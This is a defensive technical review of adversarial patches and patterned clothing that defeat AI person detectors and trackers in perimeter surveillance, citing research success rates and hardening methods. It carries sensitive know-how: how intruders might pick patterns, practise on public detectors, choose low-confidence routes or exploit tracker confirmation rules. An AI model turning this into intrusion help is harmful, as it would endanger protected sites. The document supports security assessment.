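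T-shirts designed against each detector made YOLOv2 miss the wearer in 74 percent of frames, YOLOv3 in 70 percent, Mask R-CNN in 86 percent and Faster R-CNN in 93 percent. Clothing with random colours made YOLOv2 miss the wearer in 9 percent of frames and the other detectors in none, so the computed pattern caused nearly all of the effect. Larger garments generally worked better, with a dress hiding the wearer in 89 percent of frames and a skirt in 29 percent. These figures come from six short videos per garment, and the 192 frames show the same three people, so they are far from independent trials.

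The texture's success also depended on how large the wearer appeared in the frame. YOLOv3 uses separate branches to detect people who appear large, medium-sized or small. The texture probably worked mainly against the middle branch, but the people in the videos appeared too large for that branch. Hu and colleagues therefore halved the size of the frames before testing, which an intruder cannot do to a site's video.

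The detectors in these three studies date from about 2015 to 2018, so their miss rates are not reliable estimates for products on sale today.

### Newer detectors, mostly at close range

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a patch called TriPatch on Faster R-CNN and seven YOLO models, up to YOLOv9 from 2024. A detector usually produces several overlapping boxes for one person and then deletes all but the best. TriPatch lowers the confidence scores, shifts the boxes away from the person and disrupts this deletion step, so that one stage is less able to compensate for errors in another.

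The measure was average precision, which combines the share of people found with the share of boxes that are correct, across all thresholds. Each detector's score on unaltered pictures counts as 100 percent. On the Inria photographs, digital patches designed against each model reduced the score to 7 percent for both YOLOv8 and YOLOv9, and to 28 percent for Faster R-CNN. In the same comparison, patches made by the 2019 board method reduced YOLOv9's score to 16 percent. Several generations of detector design have therefore not removed the weakness, at least when the patch designer has the model.

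Such percentages are hard to compare between papers. Yan and colleagues report that the 2019 method reduces YOLOv2's average precision to about 6 percent on the Inria photographs, while Hu and colleagues measured 35 percent. Differences in patch size or placement could explain the gap, since larger patches work better.

The physical evidence for TriPatch is much narrower. Volunteers wore a printed patch 24 centimetres square at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera, facing it or turned by 30 degrees. The paper reports high success rates from 20 trials of each combination, and describes 1.5 metres as typical of far-range surveillance. That distance might suit a camera at a door, but a perimeter camera commonly has to detect people tens of metres away.

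Huang and colleagues designed clothing to work against cameras mounted high up, such as those beside roads, whose view is closer to that of a perimeter camera. They optimized it over continuous sequences of a moving body as well as single pictures. In physical tests it succeeded against YOLOv2 in about 90 percent of cases and against a later YOLO model in about 75 percent, so mounting a camera high up is not enough of a defence by itself.

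They also report that the detector's mean confidence fell from 84 to 39 percent. At the hypothetical site described earlier, a box with a score of 0.39 would be discarded at a threshold of 0.5 but kept at 0.3. The mean does not show how many frames scored above each threshold, so an operator would need the full distribution of scores to predict the effect of lowering the threshold. A tracker may also still follow a person whom the detector misses in many frames.

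### Patterns against an unknown detector

An intruder seldom knows which detector a site uses, so he depends on transfer, meaning that a pattern designed against one model also works against another. In the digital tests by Xu and colleagues, a shirt designed against one of their two detectors succeeded against the other in only 10 to 13 percent of frames. A shirt designed against both reached 53 percent on YOLOv2 and 47 percent on Faster R-CNN, compared with 74 and 61 percent for shirts designed against each alone.

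Hu and colleagues used real clothing to test whether a pattern made to fool one detector also fools others. The results varied widely between pairs of detectors. The table shows the average share of frames in which each detector missed the wearer.

| Clothing designed against | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 74% | 53% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
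| YOLOv3 | 52% | 70% | 1% | 4% | 45% |
| Faster R-CNN | 62% | 24% | 93% | 85% | 90% |
| Mask R-CNN | 55% | 36% | 87% | 86% | 84% |

The garment designed against YOLOv2 had no effect on Faster R-CNN, but the garment designed against Faster R-CNN worked to some extent on every other detector. Similar design explains part of this, since Mask R-CNN extends Faster R-CNN, but not why transfer is so much stronger in one direction. A vendor's demonstration that a product resists one published pattern is therefore weak evidence that it resists others. A system could detect the wearer of one garment in every frame and miss the wearer of another in nine frames out of ten.

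Yan and colleagues claim stronger transfer between detectors. In their digital tests, average precision stayed below 45 percent for every pairing of the detector used to design the pattern and the detector attacked. However, their text and table are inconsistent about which detector was which in each pairing, so the individual figures are unreliable. They also tested published research models, while a commercial product may use different training images, thresholds and filters.

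### Why a site camera is harder to fool

Digital tests leave out much of what happens to a pattern between the printer and the detector. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters by simulating patches on 14,651 road signs in real street photographs, matching each patch to the sign's angle and lighting. They compared the results with those from a simpler type of simulation, common in earlier research, that pastes a patched drawing of a sign onto random backgrounds.

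A patch about 25 centimetres square had a success rate of 89 percent against one detector in the simple simulation and 39 percent in the realistic one. For another detector, the figures were 57 and 28 percent. The largest gaps between the two simulations, including those for detectors trained to resist patches, were 50 to 60 percentage points. Lighting mattered more than viewing angle. Leaving out realistic lighting raised the success rate by 23 percentage points against one detector and by 14 against another.

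The attacker in these tests knew the detector, so an attacker without that knowledge would probably do worse. Road signs are also flat and rigid, while people bend and turn. *VFACamou* (2026), a study of adversarial camouflage, notes that most physical attacks were designed for rigid objects and generalize poorly to people.

But the gap shrank as the patch grew. With two patches of about 25 by 50 centimetres on each sign, attacks on undefended detectors succeeded 96 to 100 percent of the time in the simple simulation and 82 to 86 percent of the time in the realistic one. Patterned clothing can cover most of a person's body, so realistic conditions may reduce its effect less than they reduce the effect of a small patch.

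Distance is probably a fixed camera's best protection. When Hu and colleagues moved their volunteers from 1.6 to 7 metres away from the camera, the T-shirt's success rate against YOLOv2 fell from 79 to 26 percent because fewer pixels were left to show the pattern. The table uses the 1,080-row camera from the earlier examples, with a 30-degree vertical field of view, and a detector that shrinks each frame to a third of its width and height.

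| Distance | 40 cm board in the frame | 40 cm board at the detector | 24 cm patch at the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 403 pixels | 134 pixels | 81 pixels |
| 7 m | 115 pixels | 38 pixels | 23 pixels |
| 30 m | 27 pixels | 9 pixels | 5 pixels |
| 60 m | 13 pixels | 4 pixels | 3 pixels |

At 30 metres, where a standing person still meets CPNI's minimum height, the 24 cm patch is only five pixels wide in the image the detector receives, and most of its detail has blurred into an average colour. A pattern of large shapes across a whole garment would also lose detail, but less of it.

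When comparing results from different cameras, assessors should use the number of pixels on the person rather than the distance in metres, because a long lens can show a person at 40 metres as large as a phone shows him at five. A longer lens or a detector that accepts larger frames provides more detail about the intruder, but it also reproduces more of any pattern he wears.

The direction of view matters too. The repeating texture hid its wearer almost completely from the front and back but worked less well from the side, where the camera sees less cloth. A camera that looks along a sterile zone sees someone crossing between the fences mainly from the side, and would see their chest only if they walked towards it along the strip.

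Cameras differ in how they adjust colour, sharpen edges and suppress noise, and each step can alter a printed pattern. In their survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) describe the results of physical attacks as highly sensitive to changes of camera and distance. They cite REAP and studies that varied the camera or covered a full range of distances, and conclude that success with one camera or at one distance cannot support strong claims about real use. Patch designers have responded with patches meant to work on many cameras, so the protection that camera differences provide may weaken.

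Compression is less certain to weaken an adversarial pattern, because the smoothness term steers the software towards broad areas of colour, which compression preserves better than fine detail. Tsifouti's results are for ordinary intruders, so they do not show whether compression would degrade the pattern more than the picture of the person. An assessor can find out only by testing both at the site's own settings.

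Some printed patterns disappear from the camera's image at night. A near-infrared camera working under an infrared lamp does not record ordinary colour, and dyes that look different by day can look alike. Ink alone usually has little effect on a thermal camera's image.

A pattern designed to fool a neural detector does not stop motion detection. Bold colours may even make the wearer easier to detect, because they increase the contrast with grass or gravel. Motion detection protects the site against such patterns only if it can raise an alarm without the neural detector's confirmation.

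### Why laboratory rates can also be too low

Most experiments test one finished pattern across ordinary variation in people and scenes. An intruder preparing for a particular site can try several patterns in front of a similar camera and bring only the one that works. Cameras are on public sale, and many detectors are free to download. If a vendor has built its product on a public detector, an intruder may be able to practise against a similar one without learning the product's name. Thys and colleagues expected a patch designed with footage from the target scene to work better than one based on general photographs, but they did not test this.

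Laboratory averages also include positions that an intruder can avoid. The 74 percent rate for the repeating texture on YOLOv2 is averaged over a full turn of the body, including side views, where the pattern works less well. An intruder whose route keeps him facing the camera would get the higher frontal rate, provided he was close enough.

In tests at two metres, the detector also gives a person a high confidence score before the pattern is added. Suppose that score is 0.95 and the detection threshold is 0.5. The pattern then has to lower the score by more than 0.45. Near the far end of the zone, in poor light, the same person might score only 0.55, and a reduction of 0.06 would hide them. The camera reproduces the pattern less well at that distance, but a smaller reduction is enough. Tests at a few metres cannot show which effect is stronger.

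*A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras* (2025), by researchers from Ben-Gurion University and Fujitsu, shows that distance, angle, height and ambient light directly affect a detector's confidence in detecting a person who wears no pattern. The researchers found areas of a fixed street scene where confidence was low and used them to plan routes that were less likely to lead to detection. For some intruders, choosing such a route may be easier and more reliable than printing a patterned garment.

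If a person in patterned clothing crosses the far end of a zone and no alarm sounds, the cause may be the distance rather than the pattern. To check, testers should have the same person repeat the crossing in ordinary clothes and in clothes with a random pattern, on the same route and in the same light. If the system misses nine of ten crossings in the adversarial pattern and eight of ten in ordinary clothes, the cause is probably a weak spot in the camera's coverage rather than the pattern.

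### Use in real intrusions

These results come from experiments with volunteers and altered photographs, so they do not show whether anyone has used an adversarial pattern to enter a protected site. Thys and colleagues describe an intruder sneaking past a camera behind a small board, but only as a possibility, and they cite no actual case.

Incident records might not show whether a pattern can hide a person either. If a pattern worked, the system would raise no alarm, and staff who discovered the intrusion later might blame poor light, a badly set threshold or an inattentive guard. They could identify the cause only if the site had kept the video and someone reran it through the same detector to check the detection scores.

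## How well can detectors be hardened against adversarial patterns?

Researchers have tried to harden detectors against adversarial patterns by training them on images containing these patterns, blacking out suspicious regions before detection, and running detectors on many partly masked copies of each frame. These methods can help against a patch that covers a small part of the body. Clothing printed with an adversarial pattern is much harder to counter, and only training on images containing such patterns has shown much success against it.

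### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The measured strength of a defence depends heavily on what the attacker knew. In a fixed evaluation, testers design a pattern against the unprotected detector, then add the defence and test the same pattern again. In an adaptive evaluation, they design the pattern against the detector and the defence together, as an intruder who knew about the defence would.

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) ran both kinds of test on 1,000 pictures from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, with a 100-by-100-pixel digital patch added to each. The table gives average precision in percent, averaged over all object classes. Without a patch, the unprotected detector scored 49.0.

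| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| JPEG compression | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| Smoothing the whole picture | 38.1 | 17.5 |
| Smoothing only areas of sharp detail | 35.2 | 15.9 |
| Segment and Complete | 45.0 | 44.0 |

JPEG compression recovered about two-thirds of the lost score against the fixed attack but only about a tenth against the adaptive attack, because the testers could find patterns that survived compression. A site should therefore not rely on its own video compression for protection against an intruder who has planned for compression.

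A detector's score against adaptive attacks is still an upper limit on its robustness, because a better attack could lower it. The teams that invent defences usually also design the attacks that test them, and they may stop looking for stronger attacks too early.

### Training on attacked pictures

In adversarial training, engineers attack the training pictures but keep the correct boxes, so the detector learns to find objects despite the attack. They look for the weights W that give the lowest value of

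average over pictures x of [ maximum over allowed changes d of Loss(W, x + d) ]

The loss measures how wrong the detector's boxes are. The maximum represents the attacker choosing the most harmful change, and the engineers then adjust the weights to reduce the resulting loss. The protection depends on which changes the engineers allow the attacker to make during training, so a detector trained against small patches may not be protected against patterns that cover a whole garment.

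*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines two kinds of change to training pictures to cover both. It gives each object a 50 percent chance of carrying a patch, placed at random within the object's box. It divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the 32 where changes affect the detector's error most. It also adds invisibly faint noise to the whole picture, changing each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness steps.

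They tested versions of Faster R-CNN with digital attacks designed against each version. The attacks were the board patch by Thys and colleagues, the repeating clothing texture by Hu and colleagues, and a later clothing texture that resembles ordinary camouflage. For the two textures, they placed a computer-generated clothed figure in photographs of real scenes. The table gives average precision for detecting people.

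| Training | Board patch | Repeating texture | Camouflage texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Faint noise only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Both, with whole patches | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Both, with selected squares (PBCAT) | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on patches alone gave almost no protection, even against the board patch. Making the training patches much larger did not solve the problem. Li and colleagues suspect that a large patch covers so much of the object that the detector has little left to learn from.

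The full method slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs, from a score of 96.2 to 95.4. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 34 hours for faint noise alone. The finished detector needs no extra computing time, because training changes only its weights.

However, the hardened detector is still vulnerable. It scored 92.5 on the rendered scenes without an attack, and the repeating texture lowered that score by about a third. The benefit of hardening also varied between detectors. It raised the score of a detector called FCOS against the board patch only from 53.9 to 58.0, and the hardened DN-DETR, another detector, scored just 16.8 against the repeating texture.

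Li and colleagues did not test any YOLO model. Their method starts from a network already adversarially trained on a very large image collection, and they found no such network for current YOLO designs. A vendor whose product uses YOLO would have to do that training before using the method.

An intruder without access to the hardened model is much less dangerous. Patches designed on the ordinary Faster R-CNN reduced that detector's score to between 32 and 54, but the hardened version still scored 86 to 91 against the same patches. A vendor can therefore gain some protection by keeping its model private, though an intruder who buys the same product can still test patterns on it.

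Evidence from physical tests is limited. Li and colleagues ran the hardened detector on four videos of people in patterned clothing and report that it detected them in most frames. Other researchers had made the clothing for earlier studies, so the patterns were not designed to defeat this detector. None of these tests measured how well the hardened detector finds people who crawl or distant figures in poor light. Even if hardening reduces average accuracy only slightly, it could reduce it more in these cases, so a site should repeat its staged crossings after any change of model.

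### Finding and masking the pattern

Masking defences remove suspected adversarial patches from the image without changing the detector. In Segment and Complete, a second neural network marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch, and the software blacks them out before passing the image to the detector.

An attacker can design the patch to fool the second network too, so that it marks only part of the patch. To fill in the rest, the software checks every square of certain sizes and covers each one that nearly matches the marked pixels. Suppose a square patch contains 10,000 pixels and the tolerance is 20 percent, or 2,000 pixels. If the network marks 8,500 of the patch's pixels and nothing else, the marked area differs from the patch by 1,500 pixels, so the software covers the whole patch. If the network misses more than 2,000 pixels, full coverage is no longer guaranteed.

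Most of the protection came from training the second network on attacks against itself, which raised the score under the adaptive attack on COCO from 18.7 to 40.5. Filling in the shape raised it further, to 44.0. The defence did not reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures, but the site has to run the second network on every frame.

Liu and colleagues also tested photographs of real printed patches designed to make a detector report an object that was not there. The attack's success rate fell from 7.97 to 2.17 percent, or from 11 successes to three in 138 photographs. The sample is small, and these patches were not meant to hide anyone.

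A network trained on known patches may miss a new kind. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, avoid training by looking for two properties that they expect any patch to have. The first is that a patch has little to do with its surroundings. The software measures how much one small window of the picture reveals about the next, using a quantity called mutual information:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

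H(A) is the uncertainty about window A, and H(A|B) is the uncertainty that remains once window B is known. The difference between the two is larger on grass, where one window helps to predict the next, than at the edge of an unrelated pattern.

The other property is a difference in image quality. The software compresses the picture again and measures how much each area changes, because areas with different compression histories change by different amounts. It combines the two measurements into a map, uses a general-purpose segmentation model to find exact outlines, and blacks out the regions that match.

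This works with any detector, but the segmentation model adds computation. The assumption about image quality is also more plausible for a patch pasted into an image file than for a printed one. A camera records a printed jacket and the grass behind it in the same exposure and compresses them together, so much of the difference in quality may disappear.

Li and colleagues tested ten defences that do not use adversarial training, including Segment and Complete, under adaptive attacks. Against the board patch, Segment and Complete scored 57.1, compared with 37.3 for the unprotected detector. The best of the ten, a masking method called Jedi, scored 64.4. Two did worse than the unprotected detector.

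Against the repeating texture, none of the ten scored above 6.0, and Segment and Complete scored 0.3. This does not contradict the 44.0 that Liu and colleagues measured, because they used other pictures and a small square patch. But it shows that surviving its inventors' adaptive attack is weak evidence that a defence will work against a different type of pattern. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so independent confirmation would be valuable, though scores this close to zero leave little doubt.

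Patterned clothing is a problem for masking even when the software finds the pattern perfectly. Blacking out a patterned coat and trousers hides most of the person, leaving the detector with only a head, two hands and a black shape.

A perimeter site could instead raise an alarm when it detects the pattern, because nobody should be in the sterile zone, whatever they are wearing. Liu and colleagues mention that their mask could be used this way. The difficulty is unwanted alarms. DetectorGuard, an earlier defence that raises alerts, gave false ones on 0.1 to 5.2 percent of unaltered images, depending on the detector and dataset. At five frames per second, even a 0.1 percent rate would mean false alerts on 432 frames per camera per day. These would probably come in clusters, but a site that follows CPNI's limit of ten alarms per kilometre per day could tolerate few of them.

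### Guaranteed detection from masked copies

A certified defence comes with a proof that no pattern within stated limits can hide a given object. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) provides such a proof without finding the patch. The software draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture. For each line, it makes two copies of the picture, blacking out a different side of the line in each. It then runs an ordinary detector on the 120 copies and the original.

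In the earlier examples' 1,080-row camera image, a person 30 metres away fills rows 500 to 607, counted from the top. The horizontal lines are 35 rows apart, at rows 490, 525, 560, 595 and so on. A 40-centimetre board on the person's chest fills rows 530 to 557. A patterned coat and trousers fill rows 515 to 600.

| Masked part of the picture | What remains of the person | Board visible? | Clothing pattern visible? |
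|---|---|---|---|
| Below row 525 | Head and shoulders | No | Yes |
| Above row 560 | Legs | No | Yes |
| Above row 595 | Feet | No | Yes |
| Below row 490 | Nothing | No | No |

The mask blacks out the board, so in the copy that keeps only the legs, the detector receives the same pixels as it would if the person carried no board. If it can recognize a person from those legs, no pattern on the board can prevent detection. An assessor repeats this check for every position where a patch of the stated size could be. The proof is complete if, for each position, the detector finds the person in at least one patch-free copy. The proof also covers an attacker who knows the whole method, so no separate adaptive test is needed.

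The proof assumes that a mask can cover the entire pattern and still leave enough of the person to recognize. The clothing breaks this assumption because every masked copy that shows part of the person also shows part of the pattern. The detector might still find the person in a copy with only a piece of the pattern, but nothing guarantees it, especially if the texture repeats.

The software also has to merge duplicate boxes, and an attacker could try to exploit this step by creating a misleading box in the original picture. Suppose the detector finds the legs in a masked copy and draws box m, while g is the person's true box. The software deletes m only if a box from the original picture covers more than 60 percent of it. That other box must then cover more than this share of g:

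(0.6 × area of m − area of m outside g) / area of g

If m lies entirely inside g and is 44 percent of the size of g, the result is about 26 percent. The person therefore cannot disappear from the output, but the remaining box may be the wrong size. Like partial cover, this can make the alarm rule give the wrong result.

Xiang and colleagues measured certified recall, the share of objects for which the proof succeeds. They counted an object as found if a box covered any part of it. Certified recall was between 10.3 and 22.5 percent across three picture collections and two detectors, with a square patch covering 1 percent of the picture placed anywhere on the object. With two patches of half a percent each, it was 5.1 percent in a small trial. These figures are minimums. The proof allows for every combination of pixels in the patch, which a real printed pattern cannot produce, so the detector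 may well find many of the other objects.

The figures do not apply directly to a fence. One percent of a high-definition frame equals a square 144 pixels wide, which is larger than the person at 30 metres. The 40-centimetre board covers only about 0.04 percent of the frame. To get a relevant figure, an assessor can run the published certification procedure on the site's own footage with a realistic patch size.

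Average precision on unaltered pictures fell by between 0.1 and 1.4 points. The method needs much more computation, because the detector has to run 121 times per frame. Xiang and colleagues reduced the time to 40 milliseconds per picture, but this took eight graphics processors, smaller pictures and a third as many lines. They suggest checking only some of the frames. With one check per second, a person running across a ten-metre zone at 4.3 metres per second would be checked two or three times.

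### Defences in commercial products

Researchers tested these methods on published detectors, and the tests do not show whether any commercial perimeter product includes them. Dela Cruz and colleagues describe defences for surveillance as fragmented, and warn that many apparent improvements disappear when the camera, distance or type of pattern changes.

When a vendor claims that its product resists adversarial patterns, the buyer should ask whether the tests included whole garments, how many pixels tall the person was, and whether the attackers designed their patterns against the finished product with its defence switched on. The buyer also needs the probability of detection and the unwanted alarm rate with and without the defence, measured on ordinary intruders at the same threshold.

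## Does fooling single frames also defeat tracking?

A system can still raise an alarm when its detector misses a person in some frames, because the tracker combines detections over time. The printed shirt that Xu and colleagues tested hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 57 percent of frames, but the detector found him in the other 43 percent. Whether those detections lead to an alarm depends on how many the tracker requires and how they are spread over the crossing.

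### Predict, match, confirm, delete

Most systems use tracking by detection, in which the tracker works from the detector's boxes. For each new frame, the tracker goes through four steps:

1. It predicts where each object should be now, assuming that the object has kept its speed and direction.
2. It matches the predictions with the new boxes. A common measure of fit is intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.
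3. It starts a tentative track for each unmatched box and confirms the track after enough further matches.
4. It keeps a track that has no matching box for a while, then deletes it after enough misses.

Suppose a man runs across the view 30 metres from the 1,080-row camera in the earlier examples, where one metre covers 67 pixels. At 4.3 metres per second and five frames per second, he moves 58 pixels between frames. His box is only about 34 pixels wide, so consecutive boxes do not overlap and the match depends on the predicted position. If the prediction is 10 pixels off, the predicted and detected boxes share 24 pixels of a combined width of 44, an intersection over union of 0.55.

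After the first detection, however, the tracker has no estimate of his speed and predicts he will stay where he is. A tracker that matches only by overlap could start a new track in every frame and never confirm one. At 25 frames per second, he moves only 12 pixels between frames, so the boxes overlap. This could be one reason the lower frame rate affected runners in Tsifouti's tests.

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), a study of trackers for self-driving cars, cites a recommended setting, at 30 frames per second, of confirming a track after six frames with a detection and deleting it after 60 without one. A tracker with these settings can confirm a person in 0.2 seconds and keeps the track for two seconds after the last detection.

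### The 5-of-10 rule

Suppose a tracker confirms a person if the detector finds him in at least five of ten consecutive frames. If the detector finds him with probability p in each frame, and the frames are independent, the chance of confirmation in one ten-frame window is

P(confirmed) = sum over k from 5 to 10 of C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k)

Here C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of ten. The table also shows the chance of at least one confirmation in several separate windows.

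| Detection rate per frame | One window | Three windows | 20 windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 95% | over 99.99% |
| 0.3 | 15% | 39% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 3% |

At a rate of 0.3, confirmation is unlikely in any one window but 96 percent likely over 20. At five frames per second, 20 windows take 40 seconds, but someone walking across a ten-metre zone at 1.4 metres per second is there for about seven seconds, long enough for three windows. A tracker that checks the latest ten frames after every new frame does somewhat better than the table shows, but the 96 percent applies only to someone who stays in view for much longer.

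Requiring two detections in ten frames instead of five to confirm a track would raise the chance of confirmation in one window from 15 to 85 percent when the per-frame detection probability is 0.3. It would also produce more false tracks. If the detector wrongly reports a person at the same spot in 5 percent of frames, again independently, false tracks would rise from about three per camera per day to about 3,700.

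### Why misses come in runs

Consecutive frames are rarely independent, because they show the same person from nearly the same angle. If a bush hides the person's legs in one frame, it probably hides them in the next, and a pattern that fools the detector while he faces the camera tends to keep working until he turns.

In an extreme case, the detector finds a person in every frame of three crossings out of ten and in no frame of the other seven. The average detection rate is 0.3, as in the table, but the chance of confirmation is 30 percent however long each crossing lasts. That is twice the chance for one independent window and less than a third of the chance for 20 windows.

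The same problem affects detectors that score well. A detector that finds people in 90 percent of frames might miss a few frames in every crossing, and the tracker would still confirm almost everyone. With the same score, it might instead miss every frame of one crossing in ten, perhaps because that person crawled, and one intruder in ten would cause no alarm. A buyer should therefore ask for the share of crossings in which the tracker confirmed a track.

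### The 98 percent requirement

Researchers often argue that tracking protects a system against patterns that only sometimes hide a person. Jia and colleagues calculated that an attack on the detector must succeed in more than 98 percent of frames to affect tracking, and Wang, Man and colleagues (2025) repeat the figure in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*. The figure comes from how long a tracker keeps a lost track before deleting it. If it keeps the track for 60 frames, hiding the object in 59 of them, or 98.3 percent, is not enough.

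This applies to a car that the system is already tracking. An intruder at a fence usually has no track yet, so he only has to stop one from forming, which can be much easier. Suppose a tracker running at 30 frames per second needs six consecutive detections to start a track, and a pattern hides its wearer in 70 percent of frames. If the frames are independent, the pattern would prevent a track from forming in about 90 percent of seven-second crossings.

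The 5-of-10 rule tolerates scattered misses better than a rule that requires consecutive detections. Two products with the same detector can therefore differ greatly in how well they handle misses, so a buyer should ask which kind of rule a product uses.

### Attacks on the tracker

An attacker can also make the tracker follow the wrong thing, which is called track hijacking. Jia and colleagues digitally altered 20 driving videos so that the detector missed a vehicle and instead reported a box slightly to one side of it. The tracker matched the false box to the vehicle's track and calculated a false speed from it. When the detector found the vehicle again, its track had moved too far away to match.

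Hijacking a track took two to three altered frames on average. With three frames, the attack succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time, compared with at most 25 percent for hiding the vehicle. After the attack stopped, however, the system needed six frames to confirm a new track at the recommended setting. In a sterile zone, a brief hijack would therefore delay an alarm by a fraction of a second unless the attacker kept repeating it.

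*Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that swaps the tracks of pedestrians who overlap in the picture. Each attack digitally changed about four frames, and 90 to 96 percent of attacks succeeded, depending on the tracker and the footage. The success rate of "over 95%" in the abstract holds for only one of the six combinations of tracker and footage tested.

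Their comparison also weakens the claim that hiding a person from the detector has little effect on tracking. Hiding someone for at most 20 frames broke the track in 62 to 93 percent of cases. The hidden people were close to others, so the tracker could easily go wrong when they reappeared. But an attacker needs access to the video to make such changes, and someone with that access could simply remove the intruder from the picture.

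A printed patch needs no such access. The patch in *PapMOT* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) makes the detector report a false person overlapping the real one, so that the tracker can attach the real person's track to the false box. *PapMOT* reports that printed patches worked in physical tests as well as digital ones. Such a patch could confuse a system that follows people through a crowd, but in a sterile zone it could backfire, because the false box also counts as a person and can set off the alarm.

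### Swapping tracks by movement alone

Wang and colleagues left the detector alone and used only the way one person moved near another. A tracker usually chooses the set of matches with the smallest total error, so it can swap two people even when one of them fits his own track well. In an invented example, the error is one minus the intersection over union:

| Match | Error for person A | Error for person B | Total |
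|---|---|---|---|
| Each person keeps his own track | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| The two people swap tracks | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Person B fits his own track slightly better, but the tracker swaps the two because the total is lower.

In simulated surveillance scenes, computer-controlled walkers caused a swap in 100 percent of attempts against the tracker they were optimized for, and in 74 to 93 percent against five others. Real people succeeded much less often. The researchers filmed them from a rooftop and counted the attempts in which one person's track passed to the other. For comparison, they also filmed people whose paths crossed without an attack.

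| Tracker | Similar clothes: attack | Similar clothes: no attack | Different clothes: attack | Different clothes: no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 30% | 8% | 32.5% | 6% |
| ByteTrack | 40% | 12% | 30% | 8% |
| OC-SORT | 27.5% | 6% | 32.5% | 6% |
| Deep OC-SORT | 45% | 14% | 22.5% | 10% |
| BoT-SORT | 6.5% | 4% | 5% | 2% |
| StrongSORT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last three trackers also compare people's appearance, but that alone does not explain their results, because Deep OC-SORT did worst of all when the two people dressed alike. Another tracker, DeepSORT, relies mainly on appearance and made errors in 22.5 to 40 percent of cases without any attack. So the choice of tracker matters at least as much as whether anyone is attacking it. StrongSORT's zero is encouraging, but it was the slowest of the six. It also failed in 84 percent of the simulated attacks, so more precise movements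 might defeat it outside simulation too.

### What each error does at a perimeter

Dela Cruz and colleagues distinguish missed detections, which can suppress an alarm, from tracking errors, which can switch identities or create long-lived false paths. At a fence, the worst outcome is that the tracker never confirms the intruder and the guard receives no alarm. This can happen without any attack on the tracker if the detector misses the intruder in enough frames.

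A late alarm is less obvious in test results. Suppose a man walks across the ten-metre zone in seven seconds, and the detector misses him for the first five because of his angle to the camera. At five frames per second, the 5-of-10 rule confirms him after about six seconds, when he is more than eight metres across. If the alarm rule then requires two more seconds of movement, he leaves the zone before the alarm sounds. Testers should therefore record where the person was when each alarm sounded.

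Identity switches matter less in a sterile zone than in a busy area. In a car park or at a public entrance, a guard may be following one suspect among many people, and a switch can send the response to the wrong person. In a sterile zone, any person should cause an alarm, whichever track the system assigns them. Someone who crosses alone also has nobody to swap identities with, and the movements that Wang and colleagues tested are not meant to hide the attacker from the detector.

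There are exceptions. If a maintenance worker is in the zone and the guard has told the system to ignore him, an intruder who takes over his track may not trigger an alarm. A switch can also start a new track and reset the timer of a rule that requires two seconds of movement. Counting frames with any person in the zone, regardless of track, can avoid the second problem. However, unrelated false detections would then add up to an alarm more often.

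### Cameras that follow a track

A pan-tilt-zoom camera has motors that turn it and zoom its lens. Some systems control these automatically to keep a tracked person in the middle of the picture at a steady size. If the track is wrong, the camera turns the wrong way and may lose the person.

Tracking software often uses a single-object tracker, which follows one chosen target by its appearance. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, a 2023 survey, describes a pattern on a television screen that misled one such tracker. *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2022) describes AttrackZone, an attack that uses projected light to pull the tracker's box away from its target. In real-world tests, it succeeded on average 89 percent of the time with patterns prepared in advance and 81 percent with patterns computed on the spot. It typically took 0.3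 to 3 seconds.

Nearly all of these tests involved vehicles. Only one of the nine scenarios with prepared patterns involved tracking a pedestrian, who entered a building while the projector lit the opposite wall. Other light washed out the pattern in half of the failures with prepared patterns, and Muller and colleagues note that open fields offer few surfaces to project onto. This attack would therefore be difficult in a well-lit sterile zone on open ground.

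Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, tested what happens when a misled tracker controls movement. They printed a pattern on an umbrella that made the tracker of a person-following drone draw too small a box. The drone's software treats a smaller box as a greater distance, so the drone flew closer. When they designed patterns against the tracker in a drone they had built, the attack always brought the drone close enough for an attacker to capture it, crash it or attack its sensors. They also produced the effect on three commercial drones.

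A camera on a fixed pole cannot approach, but it might zoom in to restore the size of the box and no longer cover the ground on either side. This is an inference from the similar way drones and cameras are controlled, and the success rates for drones do not apply to cameras.

Even when a moving camera tracks one person perfectly along the fence, a second person can cross the ground it has turned away from. Fixed cameras should therefore cover the whole sterile zone and raise the alarms, while the moving camera gives the guard a closer view. Assessors can test this by staging a second crossing while the camera follows the first person, then checking whether the guard learns of it.

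## Do thermal cameras and extra sensors close the gaps?

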